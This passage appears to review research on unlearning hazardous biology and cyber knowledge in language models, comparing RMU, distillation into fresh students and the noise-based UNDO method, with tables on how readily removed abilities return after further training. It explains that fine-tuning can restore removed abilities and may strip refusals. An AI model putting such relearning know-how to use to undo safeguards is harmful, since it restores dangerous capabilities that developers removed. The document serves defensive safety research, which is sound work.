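Some developers try to remove a dangerous ability from a model, which is called unlearning, instead of teaching the model not to use it. Further training can undo this too, bringing the ability back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the new data are harmless and do not contain the forgotten material.

In Shang's unlearning experiment, the teacher came from the Deep Ignorance project, which filters hazardous biology out of the pre-training text. The student, Zephyr-7B, had learned this material. The researchers compared this student with a Zephyr treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The table shows accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

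| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% |

The distilled student recovered hardly any knowledge, but it started with more left than the RMU model. It also lost more general ability, averaging 51.4% compared with the RMU model's 56.9%. Shang and colleagues don't give the original Zephyr's score on the biology questions, so it is unclear how much knowledge either method removed.

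Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a harder test by training models directly on the forgotten material. In one experiment, they built a small model that knew English and Korean and an "oracle" that had seen only English. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialised student to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, and both did so almost perfectly. But when Lee's group then trained the two models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the student, which learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

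The student's starting weights matter because a loss on outputs stops changing the student once its outputs match the teacher's. A student that already knows Korean can match a teacher that shows no Korean by suppressing the language, while most of the weights that encode it stay intact. Later training then only has to undo the suppression. A student that starts from random weights has no Korean to recover, because matching that teacher does not teach it any.

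The oracle is unrealistic, since a developer who had one could release it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student with forward KL. These students also relearned more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. Distillation with forward KL can thus produce a durable result, at least when the student never had the ability.

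Training from random weights costs far more than fine-tuning. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ is a model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength and α sets how much of the original to replace. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO was also used to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning there too, but the MMLU score fell by 4.9 points on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair phase was too short.

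Moving the weights far from their starting point does not guarantee durability. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the changes should target weights that matter for the unwanted ability and spare those that other abilities need. UNDO damages the whole network, which may be partly why repairing it takes so much training.

All of Shang's students started from conventionally pre-trained weights. Lee's results suggest that the distilled Zephyr would quickly recover its knowledge if someone trained it on biology, which GSM8K does not test. The SmolLM2 student probably also kept much of its ability to give harmful answers, which would be consistent with its failure once a fifth of the new data was harmful.

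Starting from random weights might not solve this problem for refusals. A teacher that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still answer ordinary chemistry questions, so a new student could learn the chemistry along with the refusals. Its refusals might then be as easy to remove as the teacher's. Lee and colleagues tested only the removal of abilities, so their results don't show whether this happens.
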